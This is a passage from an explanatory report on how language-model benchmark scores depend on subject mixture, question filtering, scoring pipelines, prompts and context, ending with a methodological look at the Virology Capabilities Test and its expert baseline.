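Different models lead on hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis reports the lowest rate, 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The formula above gives about 57% for Claude Fable 5.2, with some uncertainty from rounding.

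Claude Fable 5.2 therefore gave wrong answers to about 12% of all the questions. A model with a hallucination rate of 4% can't give wrong answers to more than 4% of them, however little it knows. In the index, one wrong answer cancels one right answer. Someone for whom a wrong answer does much more harm than a right answer does good might reasonably prefer one of the Gemini models.

### Which model leads a domain

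Models from three laboratories led the six domains in 2025, so Jackson and colleagues conclude that people should choose a model by its results in the domain they need.

That advice is sensible, but first place in a domain may be weak evidence that a model is better than the others. The index has a wider margin of error than accuracy because right answers raise it and wrong answers lower it. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% of all the questions right and about 31% wrong. At those rates, its index in a domain of 1,000 questions, the average size in the first version, would have a 95% interval of about ±5 points. Two models that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely, but a narrow lead could still be luck. Picking the best of 36 models also favours lucky ones, just as picking the best of 57 subjects does.

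Jackson and colleagues ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found that the index hardly changed, so they run the full test only once. But those repeats used the same questions, so they can't show how much a domain's score would change with different ones.

### Why one domain's score is hard to compare with another's

Domain scores don't reliably show what a model knows best, because of how Jackson and colleagues selected the questions. GPT-5 wrote the questions from textbooks, official documents and similar sources. The researchers then tried each question on models from several laboratories and used the results to keep the set difficult.

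Removing easy questions can distort a comparison between subjects. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly in both business and health. The test-builder then removes the questions that nearly every model gets right, which are 400 of the business questions and 100 of the health questions. The model had answered all of these correctly, so it now has 300 of 600 in business (50%) and 600 of 900 in health (67%), a 17-point gap caused entirely by the filter.

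Filtering can also hide a real gap between domains. If models know most of the ordinary facts in one domain and few in another, they may still score similarly in both when the test builder keeps only hard questions. Either way, the score applies only to the questions the builder kept, not to the whole domain.

The filter may also affect some models more than others. It tends to remove questions that the models used for filtering got right, including by luck, so those models may do worse on the final set than equally knowledgeable models that weren't used for filtering. On the other hand, Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that questions written by GPT-5 might favor GPT-5 and related models.

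Artificial Analysis also makes domain scores harder to interpret by showing them as a colour map, normalised within each domain so that the best model is green and the worst is red. Suppose that index scores run from −40 to 0 in law and from −10 to 30 in health. A model that leads both domains will be equally green in both, although in law it gives as many wrong answers as right ones. The colours also hide how far apart the models are, since a range of 4 points gets the same colours as a range of 40. A new model with a record score can make the others look worse even though their scores haven't changed.

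The current page uses the same kind of map and gives no numerical domain scores for any model, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and the Gemini 4 models. A law firm could use the map to see which models do better on the legal questions, but not whether even the best is reliable enough for legal work.

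## Comparing models under different mixtures of subjects

Ranking models by a single figure requires combining their scores across subjects, even when the score for each subject is reliable. Developers usually publish the total for whatever mixture of subjects their test has. That total can mislead a user whose questions cover a different mixture, even when every model took the same test.

### Re-weighting to a common mixture

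Re-weighting to a common mixture means combining each model's subject accuracies with the same weights for every model. Here are two models under two mixtures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 80 | 70 |
| Humanities | 60 | 75 |
| Total, 70% science and 30% humanities | 74 | 71.5 |
| Total, 30% science and 70% humanities | 66 | 73.5 |

The models tie at 72 when science makes up 60% of the items. A user who knows that well over 60% of their questions will be about science can choose model A without knowing the exact share.

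A model that scores higher than another in every subject also scores higher overall when both are tested on the same mixture of subjects. It can score lower overall if the mixtures differ. Suppose model C scores 82 in science and 62 in humanities, two points above model A in both. Model C gets 68 on a humanities-heavy test, while model A gets 74 on a science-heavy one. If both models' subject scores are weighted by either test's mixture, model C is two points ahead.

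Re-weighting usually reduces precision. If a test has 900 science items and 100 humanities items, giving the subjects equal weight means that half of the overall score depends on only 100 items. If accuracy is similar in both subjects, the standard error is about as large as for a balanced test with 360 items.

### Sorting 839,000 questions by subject

Re-weighting needs a subject label for every item, and many tests lack these labels. BenchHub, first released in June 2025 and since revised, provides them for 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes how it works. Each item gets one or more subjects from six broad categories and 64 narrow ones. Other labels cover the task, the answer format, the use of tools, the skill needed (knowledge, reasoning or value judgement) and whether the item concerns a particular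 culture.

BenchHub trains a language model with 7 billion parameters to assign the subject, skill and culture labels. The training data are descriptions of imaginary questions, which GPT-4o wrote to fit given combinations of labels. In a test on 307 items from existing benchmarks that have their own labels, the model's accuracy was 87.1% for subject, 96.7% for skill and 98.6% for cultural focus.

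The subject figure comes from a lenient check, in which an answer counted as correct if the original subject was among the labels assigned, even if other labels were wrong. In a stricter check, an annotator looked for both wrong and missing labels on 232 items to which the model had given at least two subjects. F1 was 83.5% for the broad categories and 75.4% for the narrow ones, so anyone using these labels to build a test of one narrow topic would need to check them by hand.

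The labels show that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to its contents. One of the developers listed the subjects advertised in each benchmark's documentation, and another did the same and agreed on 91.7% of the benchmarks. By this measure, 65.1% of the English items fell outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. For example, ToolBench tests whether models can use software tools, but some of its items require knowledge of past basketball teams.

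That 65.1% also reflects a mixture in which ToolBench and BBQ, a test for social bias, supply more than half of the English items in the paper's list of datasets. The figure therefore depends heavily on how the developers classified those two. A plain average over benchmarks could be quite different.

Tests with similar names can also differ in content. More than half of the original English MMLU covers humanities and social science, while 76.1% of KMMLU, its Korean counterpart, is STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Science and humanities have nearly equal shares of KMMLU, which implies that technology and engineering make up about half of it.

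The difference in subject mixture between MMLU and KMMLU matters when someone uses the two tests to compare a model's English with its Korean. On BenchHub's English items, Qwen3-30B scored 69.8% in humanities and social science, 82.9% in science and 84.7% in technology. Weighted by KMMLU's approximate mixture, these scores average about 81%. Weighted 55% humanities and social science and 45% science, which is closer to the English MMLU, they average about 76%. A model with equal scores on the two tests could therefore be about 5 points less accurate in Korean than in English on the same mixture of subjects.

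### Fifteen models and four mixtures

BenchHub tested 15 open models, all now out of date, on about 33,000 English and 21,500 Korean items. In 29.5% of the 105 pairs of models, the model that scored higher on the English items in Science scored lower on those in Art and Sports. For example, Qwen3-14B led Mixtral 8x7B by 79.0% to 65.3% in Science but trailed by 45.8% to 58.8% in Art and Sports. On a test with only these two subjects, Qwen3-14B would lead if Science supplied more than about 49% of the items.

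Label errors probably hide some reversals by making the categories more alike. When the developers deliberately corrupted 30% of the subject labels, the share of reversed pairs fell to between 15.6% and 18.8%.

Models with similar totals often had different strengths. Among pairs of models whose English totals were within 5 points of each other, the median gap between totals was 1.24 points. The average absolute gap within a subject was larger, with a median of 4.70 points across the same pairs.

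The developers then drew 1,000-item tests in four ways: at random, stratified by subject, with the subject mixture of Chatbot Arena, and with that of MixEval. In Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to their own prompts. MixEval is a benchmark designed to resemble real user queries. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of Chatbot Arena's questions but more than half of MixEval's. They drew 100 tests of each kind and averaged each model's scores.

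On average, a model's highest and lowest results across the four mixtures differed by 3.39 points in English and 4.95 in Korean, though the English scores in the paper's appendix give 3.7. Averaging over 100 tests removes most of the sampling error, so these differences mainly reflect the mixture. But a single 1,000-item test has a 95% interval of about ±3 points at these accuracies, so chance alone could produce a difference of similar size.

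Changing the mixture of subjects affected the order of the models much less than switching between two subjects did. In the published English averages, only two to six of the 105 pairs of models changed order between any two of the four mixtures. The models in each of these pairs scored within about 2 points of each other under both mixtures.

One of the reversals changed which model ranked first. Qwen3-Next-80B led under three of the English mixtures, but Qwen3-30B led by 74.4% to 72.7% under Chatbot Arena's. This is probably because Qwen3-30B scored almost 10 points higher in Technology. Most of that lead came from the narrow category of artificial intelligence, where Qwen3-30B scored 87.5% and Qwen3-Next-80B scored 51.8%. In most other areas of technology, the two models were within a few points of each other.

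Choosing a mixture to suit a particular use can be hard. For an English legal chatbot, the developers gave equal weight to scores on law questions, reasoning questions and questions with free-form answers, but they don't describe the last two groups as limited to law. On the combined score, Qwen3-30B came first with 70.7%, ahead of Qwen3-Next with 69.8%. On the law questions alone, Llama 3 70B led with 67.7%, followed by Qwen3-Next with 66.8%, while Qwen3-30B scored 63.8%. A law firm would learn more from legal questions that also require reasoning and a written answer.

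### What re-weighting cannot repair

Re-weighting assumes that a model's score in a subject would stay the same on the user's own questions in that subject. If the test has school-level chemistry and the user asks research-level questions, giving chemistry more weight won't fix the mismatch. Comparisons between models have the same problem when their science scores come from different questions. If one model scores 80% on easy questions and another scores 70% on hard ones, the scores don't show which model knows more science, whatever weight science gets. BenchHub doesn't label questions by difficulty.

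Re-weighting cannot correct a faulty score either. In BenchHub's results, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters) got 25.2% in mathematics, while Ministral (8 billion parameters), from the same company, got 47.5%. In physics, Mistral Small led by 81.4% to 47.0%. Such a pattern may reflect the format of the answers or the way a program extracted them more than mathematical ability. Duplicates can also distort totals, and BenchHub reports 285 pairs of nearly identical English questions in different benchmarks.

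A statistical model can adjust for differences in difficulty between tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, do this with the kind of formula that Xie and colleagues fitted to single questions. Each model has a capability C, and each test has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

With a slope of 1, a model whose capability is one unit above the test's difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below should score 27%. If enough models have taken both an easy and a hard test, their results link the two scales. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, only about a fifth of the possible model-test pairs.

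The method gives each model a single capability, so it can't represent a model that is strong in science and weak in humanities. Ho and colleagues found similarly uneven results for Claude models, which did better than predicted on a coding test and worse than predicted on one with images. Fitting the formula separately to each subject would allow for these strengths, but it would need many more results per subject and would still miss differences in difficulty within a test.

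### How evenly a model performs

A total is more informative if the model performs about equally well on all parts of the test. Uzunoğlu and colleagues proposed a measure of this called HARMONY. They first divide a test into subdomains, the clusters of items that a given model handles alike. Subdomain i has a share wᵢ of the items and an accuracy aᵢ, and μ is the overall accuracy. Each of the k subdomains then gets a closeness score K and an adjusted share p:

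Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − μ) / b)²)

pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / (w₁K₁ + … + wₖKₖ)

HARMONY = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

K is 1 when a subdomain's accuracy equals the overall accuracy, and it falls towards 0 as the difference between them grows. The constant b controls how fast it falls. HARMONY is the entropy of the adjusted shares, scaled so that it is 0 when one subdomain has all the weight and 1 when all subdomains have equal weight.

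HARMONY doesn't measure the size of the gaps between subdomains, so it can't replace the subject scores. In the earlier example, with science and humanities as the two subdomains, models A and B both get 0.66 on the science-heavy test, although A's gap is 20 points and B's is 5. Their HARMONY scores are equal because b grows with the gaps. It is normally 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomain accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 points. A model with equal accuracy in both subjects would get 0.88 on this test, not 1, because the test has more science items. If each subject supplied half the items, all three models would get 1.

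Average HARMONY over 36 models varied substantially between tests. On tests with a low average, HARMONY also tended to differ more between models. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues rebalanced the tests, accuracy shifted mainly on those with low HARMONY, such as PubMedQA. The rebalancing procedure may explain part of this pattern, since it could remove up to half of a low-HARMONY test but as little as 5% of a high-HARMONY one.

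Larger models weren't consistently more even in their accuracy across subjects. HARMONY, which measures this evenness, fell with model size in the Qwen and Llama families but rose in the Gemma and OLMo families.

### How often the order changes

The mixture of cases also matters within a single topic. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) built *AcuityBench*, a test of how well models judge how urgently a person needs medical care. It combines cases from five sources, ranging from patients' Reddit posts to cases that doctors wrote. They scored 12 models on 527 clear cases, then recalculated the scores, leaving out one source at a time.

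Leaving out one source changed individual scores by up to 13.5 points. Judging from the published results by source, the largest change was for Claude Haiku 4.5, which fell from 63% to 49% without HealthBench. HealthBench is a set of health conversations that supplies nearly half the cases. Three quarters of its cases are emergencies, which the models classified with the fewest errors, so removing it also changed the mix of correct answers.

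The ranking changed less. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed first and Llama 3.3 70B stayed last throughout. The biggest move was GPT-5-mini's drop from third place to eighth when the Reddit posts were left out. Its accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 77.8%, but five other models passed it. Third and eighth place were only 11 cases apart, out of 347.

*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports less stability at the top of a much longer list, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of 4,576 models by their average score on six tests. Under 10,000 random sets of weights, a model other than the equal-weights leader came first 38% of the time, and 23 models came first at least once. The equal-weights leader ranked 441st on MATH, one of the six tests. Some of the random weights were extreme, but with weights close to equal, the leader changed only 12% of the time.

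Equal weights don't necessarily give equal influence to different abilities. Two of the six tests, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96, so the average largely counts the same thing twice. Sha and Zhao measure such overlap by effective dimensionality:

effective dimensionality = (v₁ + v₂ + …)² / (v₁² + v₂² + …)

Each v is the variance of the scores along one of a set of uncorrelated directions. For six tests, the result is 1 if all the variation lies in a single direction and 6 if it is spread equally over six. The leaderboard's result was 1.7. For MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects it was only 1.1, and the average rank correlation between two subjects was 0.95, so changing the subjects' weights would probably have little effect on the overall order of the models that Sha and Zhao analysed.

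The three studies are easier to compare by the share of model pairs that change order. Two of them report Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If there are no ties, the share that changes order is (1 − τ) / 2.

| Comparison | Models | Pairs that change order |
|---|---|---|
| BenchHub, Science against Art and Sports | 15 | 29.5% |
| BenchHub, any two of the four English mixtures | 15 | 2–6% |
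| AcuityBench, with and without one source | 12 | 2–12% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, with and without MMLU-Pro | 4,576 | 3% |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Reversals are common between two single subjects but much rarer between two broad mixtures, because both mixtures still contain many of the same kinds of question. Even a few reversals can change which model ranks first, the result that matters most to a reader. When Sha and Zhao removed MMLU-Pro from the leaderboard, nine of the top ten models stayed in the top ten, but the leader fell to fourth.

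A user choosing between models 20 points apart can usually ignore moderate changes in the mixture of subjects. Someone choosing among the top few should re-weight the subject scores to match their own questions, and treat any remaining lead of a point or two as uncertain.

Stability also depends on which models are compared. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH and on MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, had a rank correlation of about 0.5, largely because bigger models tend to do better on both. Among 188 models with more detailed published results, many of them well known, the correlation was −0.64, and it stayed negative after Sha and Zhao controlled for model size. Shifting weight from one test to the other would therefore reorder many of the models in this smaller group.

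## Changing the prompt, the context or the scoring within one subject

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions. In a September 2026 audit of cybersecurity tests, Google's open model Gemma-4 scored 45.7% on RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions, when a program searched its written responses for an answer letter. It scored 86.6% when the program instead compared the probabilities the model gave to the letters.

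Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity tests with 48,662 questions in all. They ran ten models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general-purpose open models and four models specialised in cybersecurity. They divided an evaluation into five stages: building the dataset, writing the prompt, generating the response, extracting and scoring the answer, and aggregating the scores. They compared each test's documentation with its released code at every stage and, where they could, changed one setting while keeping the rest fixed.

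### Written answers and answer probabilities

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a short piece of text) and then choosing one. A multiple-choice test can use this process in two ways.

In generative scoring, the model writes a response and a program searches it for an option letter. If the program can't find one, the model gets no credit, even if it could have answered correctly.

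In log-probability scoring, the program gives the model the question and the options, then checks which of the letters A to D has the highest probability of coming next. This always produces an answer, and bad formatting can't lower the score because the model writes nothing. But the model also can't reason before answering, and the method requires access to the probabilities. Berriche and colleagues compared the two methods on the eight open models because the services they used for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't provide the probabilities.

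They also ran every model through their own pipeline, with the same settings for all the tests. The models write their answers, and a separate language model reads each response to identify the chosen option. The last column below averages the published results for RedSage-Bench's five tasks.

| Model | Written answer | Answer probabilities | Common pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 45.7% | 86.6% | 86.9% |
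| Qwen3.6 | 85.9% | 59.2% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS | 25.5% | 26.7% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 85.1% | 84.8% | 85.1% |
| Primus-Nemotron | 85.9% | 84.1% | 85.7% |
| RedSage-Qwen3 | 85.3% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| Primus-Merged | 79.0% | 73.8% | 75.1% |
| Foundation-Sec | 78.2% | 74.4% | 75.4% |

Switching from written answers to probabilities moves Gemma-4 from seventh place to first, and Qwen3.6 from joint first to seventh. Qwen3.6 normally reasons before it answers, which may be why it does badly when it has to choose a letter immediately.

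The GPT-OSS results show that the two methods can agree and both be wrong, so one is not a reliable check on the other. The model's two scores agree closely, and both are about what random guessing would give. It scored 84.7% in the common pipeline, so neither method had measured its knowledge.

Another weakness of log-probability scoring is that a model may favour a particular letter. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) used this method to test 11 models on MMLU. When the correct answer was moved to option A in every question, Llama 2 7B rose from 41.8% to 66.4%, and from last place to first. With the correct answer always at D, it scored 23.4%. The paper recommends showing the model all the options but comparing the probabilities of the answers' full text instead of their letters. In its tests, this reduced the bias but did not remove it.

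### Small settings with large effects

Berriche and colleagues found 15 kinds of fault across the five stages. Several of them come down to a single setting:

| Test and model | What changed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecEval, GPT-5.4 | Output limit raised from 5 tokens to 16 | 0.3% | 81.4% |
| RedSage-Bench, Qwen3.6 | Output no longer cut off at the first line break | 0.0% | 85.9% |
| RedSage-Bench, Primus-Merged | Only the start of the response, not all of it, had to match the answer letter | 0.3% | 80.0% |
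| CyberMetric, Primus-Merged | Tokens sampled at random, as the test's paper specifies, instead of always taking the likeliest | 17.2% | 57.2% |
| CTI-Bench, Qwen3.6, naming the attacker | Credit also given for related groups of hackers | 32% | 62% |

(The Qwen3.6 correction on RedSage-Bench also allowed longer output and removed the model's reasoning before looking for the answer.)

GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval doesn't measure the model's ability, because the service rejected all 2,189 requests for setting a token limit below the minimum of 16. The scoring program then treated the error messages as answers and happened to find some correct letters in them.

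Primus-Merged's score on RedSage-Bench changed because two matching rules scored the same responses differently. The model often gave the correct letter and then kept writing, which one rule accepted and the other didn't. RedSage-Bench's own program calculates both scores but doesn't label either as official.

A prompt can also fail with some models and not others. CyberMetric's prompt specified the reply format "ANSWER: X", where X stood for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X on 404 of 500 questions and scored 4.0%, and Foundation-Sec wrote nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%. Both gave valid answers once Berriche and colleagues removed the placeholder. In the common pipeline, the models scored 95.2% and 85.2%, respectively.

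Readers often can't tell which settings produced a published score. The audit looked at nine settings for each of the eight tests, or 72 in all. The documentation didn't specify 36 of them and conflicted with the released materials on another eight.

### Unreadable answers and the denominator

When a scoring program can't find an answer in a response, the evaluator must decide whether to count the question. In one CTI-Bench task, the model reads a description of a software vulnerability and has to give the standard code for that type of weakness. Gemma-4 produced only two readable codes for 1,000 descriptions, and both were correct. The test's released scoring method leaves out unreadable answers, so Gemma-4 scored 100.0%, compared with 0.2% when all 1,000 questions are counted.

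The two figures are related by

correct / all questions = (correct / readable answers) × (readable answers / all questions)

Here the first factor is 100% and the second is 0.2%. If evaluators report both, readers can tell whether a model gave wrong answers or unreadable ones.

The choice of denominator moves Gemma-4 from first to last among the ten models on this task. Neither figure is a good estimate of its ability, because it scored 70.9% in the common pipeline. But the 0.2% is a fair measure of how useful the model would be to someone whose software used the same prompt and read answers the same way.

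Mixing denominators can also reverse a comparison between tests. In the common pipeline, Gemma-4 did slightly better on SecEval (78.3%) than on the vulnerability task (70.9%). Without that pipeline, it got 9.5% on SecEval, which counts every question. A reader who compared this with the 100.0% on the vulnerability task could conclude that the model is excellent at classifying vulnerabilities and terrible at general security questions.

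### Whether the rankings hold

These problems change rankings because they affect some models more than others. When Berriche and colleagues moved from the original pipelines to the common one, nine of the ten models, all except GPT-5.4, shifted by at least three places on at least one test.

Model rankings changed most on MMLU-CS, a set of 100 questions from MMLU. Under the original pipeline, the top three models were all specialised for cybersecurity, led by Primus-Nemotron with 87%. Under the common pipeline, the top five were all general-purpose models, and Primus-Nemotron came eighth with 76%. The rank correlation between the two lists was −0.47. The two pipelines would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether specialised training had helped, even though the questions were the same.

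With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so neighbouring models on this list are hard to tell apart. Larger changes in rank are more reliable. When Berriche and colleagues redrew the questions at random 5,000 times, every shift of three or more places on any test kept its direction in at least 97.7% of the draws.

The common pipeline isn't the only reasonable one. For example, it gives no partial credit, and it uses written answers where log-probabilities would also be defensible. It also uses GPT-5.4, one of the ten models being tested, to judge the responses. However, when Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the other nine models' responses on nearly all the tasks, it gave the same verdict as GPT-5.4 in 99.6% of cases.

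Even two tests of the same skill can disagree. CTI-Bench and AthenaBench both ask models to identify the attacker from a report, but their rankings of the ten models had a Kendall's τ of only 0.24. Ignoring ties, about 38% of the pairs of models were in opposite orders. Llama 3.3 scored 70% on one test and 0% on the other. The scores can be broken down as follows:

| Llama 3.3, naming the attacker | CTI-Bench | AthenaBench | Gap |
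|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, with CTI-Bench's credit for related groups | 70% | 0% | 70 points |
| Original responses, without that credit | 44% | 0% | 44 points |
| Common pipeline | 38% | 18% | 20 points |

The credit rule accounts for 26 points of the gap, and the rest of the pipeline for about 24. The remaining 20 points are probably due to AthenaBench's harder questions, although the two tests have only 50 and 100 questions for this task.

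### Naming the subject or assigning a role

The faults so far have little to do with the topic itself, but single-topic tests often also give the model help specific to the topic. The simplest kind is naming the subject. MMLU's usual prompt begins with the subject of the questions, such as abstract algebra or marketing, and AA-Omniscience's instructions name the domain.

Alzahrani and colleagues found that removing the subject name from the prompt hardly affected how models ranked on MMLU. At most five of the 55 pairs of models changed order, compared with 15 when the correct answer was always A. Most exam questions make their subject obvious, but the name could help when a question is ambiguous. For example, "How does a worm spread?" has one answer in zoology and another in computer security.

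*TeacherLM* (2023) reports a 2% gain for a model with 7.1 billion parameters from adding MMLU's subject line to the prompt. The developers also labelled the model's training data by subject, so this model may benefit more from a subject line than other models do.

A prompt can also give the model an expert role, as CTI-Bench does with "You are a cybersecurity expert specializing in cyberthreat intelligence." This reveals the subject but supplies no facts about it. Studies since 2023 have found that such roles don't reliably improve results. The effect depends on the task, and an expert role can make factual answers less accurate. Berriche and colleagues kept the role in both versions of the test in their cybersecurity audit, so the audit doesn't show whether the role affects accuracy on CTI-Bench.

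More topical information isn't always better, either: Polak and Morgan found that describing the material property in more detail usually made ChatExtract's results worse.

### Worked examples from the subject

Many tests show the model a few solved questions before the real one. In the MMLU data that Xie and colleagues analysed, each question came after five examples. The examples could help by reminding the model of relevant facts or by showing it how to answer.

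The second seems to matter more on MMLU. Alzahrani and colleagues replaced the examples with questions from unrelated subjects and, in another run, with trivial questions that every model could answer. Accuracy changed only slightly, and the rankings didn't change drastically. If the examples had helped mainly by supplying knowledge of the subject, replacing them should have lowered accuracy more.

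The same paper reports a much larger effect in another experiment, but the baseline is probably wrong. Four models saw five examples whose correct answers all had the same letter, and their accuracy reportedly fell by 12 to 28 points. The scores after the change are averages over three subjects, but the baselines look like scores for all 57. For example, Mistral-7B's baseline is 62.4%, close to the 59.6% it scored on all of MMLU without examples.

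The paper's other three-subject experiments use college chemistry, college mathematics and global facts, on which these models scored much lower than on the average subject. If this experiment used the same three, the four models averaged 36.8% on them with no examples and 36.7% with the one-letter examples, so nearly all of the reported fall would come from the change of subjects.

Examples can matter more when the answer has an unusual format. One AthenaBench task asks the model to list the attack techniques described in a text, and the scoring program reads only the last line of the response. Berriche and colleagues ran it with no examples, with four examples, and with an instruction to reason step by step. The median model's best and worst results differed by 7 points, and the most affected model's differed by 40. These results don't show how much the examples alone contributed. A model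 could identify the right techniques in its reasoning and get no credit because it left them out of the last line.

Test designers often add the subject name and solved examples to the prompt together. The prompt for *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a version of MMLU in Latvian and Giriama, names the subject and then gives solved questions from it. Comparing that prompt with a bare question would measure the combined effect of the name and the examples.

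### Earlier turns in the conversation

In most tests, each question starts a new conversation, but people often ask a chatbot several questions in the same one. Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, studied how earlier turns affect accuracy. They report relative falls of up to 73% for some models and 32% for GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell 35 percentage points, from 47.6% to 12.8%, and GPT-4o fell 17 points, from 52.4% to 35.5%.

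The study used GPQA's 198 science questions. Before each one, the model received up to 64,000 tokens of other material. In some runs this was a series of MMLU questions with their answers, either from the sciences, medicine and mathematics or from other subjects such as law and history. In others it was real chatbot conversations on all sorts of topics, or passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein*. The researchers also varied where they put the instructions for answering. With the longest material, accuracy was:

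| Earlier material | Position of the instructions | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | With the question | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Questions from other subjects | Start only | 12.8% | 35.5% |
| Questions from the sciences | Start only | 34.0% | 44.1% |
| Questions from other subjects | Start and end | 43.8% | 51.0% |
| Questions from the sciences | Start and end | 47.5% | 48.3% |
| Chatbot conversations | End | 42.1% | 45.8% |
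| Passages from novels | End | 46.0% | 52.0% |

Both headline falls come from the second row, where the earlier questions were on other subjects and the instructions appeared only at the beginning. The relative falls were smaller, at 29% and 16%, when the earlier questions came from the sciences. But "the sciences" is a broad category, so a physics question might follow one about anatomy.

Hankache and colleagues examined the responses and identified formatting as the main cause of the lower science scores after a change of topic. After a long series of questions, models often stopped following the required format, even though all the earlier answers had used it. Gemini 1.5 Flash's 12.8% is about half of what guessing among four options would give, which suggests that many of its responses contained no answer the program could read.

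Repeating the instructions just before the question recovered about 90% of the loss for both models and removed most of the difference between the two kinds of earlier question. GPT-4o then did slightly better after questions from other subjects, though the gap is within the variation between runs. The topic of the earlier turns therefore mattered mainly when the instructions were far from the question. It is unclear why unrelated subjects disrupted the format more.

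All six models in the study are out of date, and newer ones may keep to a format better over long conversations. The result still matters for anyone who puts a whole single-topic test into one conversation to save time. Later questions would then have more text before them than earlier ones, and the score could depend on the order of the questions.

### When a document supplies the answer

Subject names, roles and examples rarely contain the answer to the question, but a supplied document may. Alzahrani and colleagues tested an extreme case by putting the test question itself into the prompt as a solved example. When the solution was correct, the models could copy it. When it was wrong, models of every size failed to answer correctly. A high score in the first case would show only that a model can find an answer in its prompt.

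Comparisons between systems with and without documents are hard to interpret unless both use the same model. For example, PerplexityAI's lead over ChatGPT in the 2023 biographies can't simply be credited to its web search.

Suppose that one model knows the answers to 80% of the questions in a subject, and that a document with the answer lets it solve half of the rest. Its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A second model knows only 30% but can find 90% of the missing answers in the documents, so its accuracy rises from 30% to 93%. The first model wins easily without documents, and the second wins narrowly with them. (This assumes that the documents never mislead either model.)

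Tests of the same subject may require different skills. Berriche and colleagues had four language models classify a sample of 2,155 questions from cybersecurity tests. In RedSage-Bench, CyberMetric, MMLU-CS and SecBench, more than 95% of the questions mainly required recalling a fact. In AthenaBench, more than 95% required analysis, usually of a text in the prompt, such as a description of an attack. A model that recalls security facts well but analyses reports poorly could therefore do well on the first four tests and badly on AthenaBench.

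Whether a test is more realistic with or without documents depends on what the user will give the model. A security analyst who pastes in an incident report needs a model that understands it, and a test without the report would leave out most of the job. If the analyst supplies no documents and the model has no search tool, a test with documents would overstate how often its answers are right. The documents should also resemble those the analyst would have. If a test-builder picks one page that is sure to contain the answer, the model doesn't have to search, choose between sources or notice when none of them covers the question.

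## Virology tests as evidence of dangerous capability

People use most single-topic scores to choose a model for a job. In biology, developers and governments also use them to judge whether a model could help someone cause harm, for example with a dangerous virus. That judgment requires a much larger inference, because written questions don't directly measure what a person could do in a laboratory with the model's help.

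A prominent test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), released in April 2025 by the pandemic-prevention organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety. It covers "dual-use" methods, which people can use for good or for harm. Every technique in it is standard in beneficial research, and SecureBio left out material that it judged too hazardous. Even a perfect score would therefore be evidence about ordinary laboratory virology, and a reader would have to extrapolate to anything more dangerous.

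### Writing and filtering the questions

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes a test that began with more than 500 questions, which 68 virologists contributed from their own laboratory experience. A typical question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process. Non-experts then tried the questions using web search, and SecureBio removed those they could answer. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

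The expert review should make the answer key far more reliable than the one for MMLU's virology questions. However, its answers are those a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio noticed a few cases in which models consistently gave a different answer. Experts who score lower than the models may struggle to determine which answer is right.

The web-search filter may also affect the comparison between people and models. Jackson and colleagues used models to filter the questions in AA-Omniscience, which tends to lower those models' scores. SecureBio used people, so the remaining questions are ones that people find hard to look up. An expert with a search engine would probably have done well on many of the discarded questions, so the gap between models and experts could be smaller on the full range of laboratory problems.

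The scoring rule can also make that gap look larger. In SecureBio's multiple-response format, the model must select all the correct answers to a question. If each question has five true-or-false statements and errors are independent, someone who judges 74% of statements correctly will get all five right about 22% of the time, while someone who judges 91% correctly will do so about 62% of the time. The second person scores almost three times as high but judges single statements correctly only 1.2 times as often.

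### Experts in their own specialities

SecureBio gave each expert virologist questions from the areas of expertise they had named, rather than all 322 questions in the test. The experts could use the internet, according to *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills*, an announcement of the test. On average, they scored 22.1%.

This way of assigning questions raises the human baseline. Suppose a virologist gets 22% right in areas that make up a quarter of the test and 10% right elsewhere. On the whole test, that person would score 13%. A model that beats the 22% has therefore passed a harder comparison than one that beats a virologist on randomly chosen virology questions. (The 10% is invented, and the real effect could be larger or smaller.)

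The 22.1% averages experts' scores on many different subsets of the test, whereas the models took the whole test. Popular specialities may therefore count for more in the experts' average than they do in the full set. For a direct comparison, SecureBio also scored each model on each expert's subset and counted how many experts it beat. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the experts on their own subsets.

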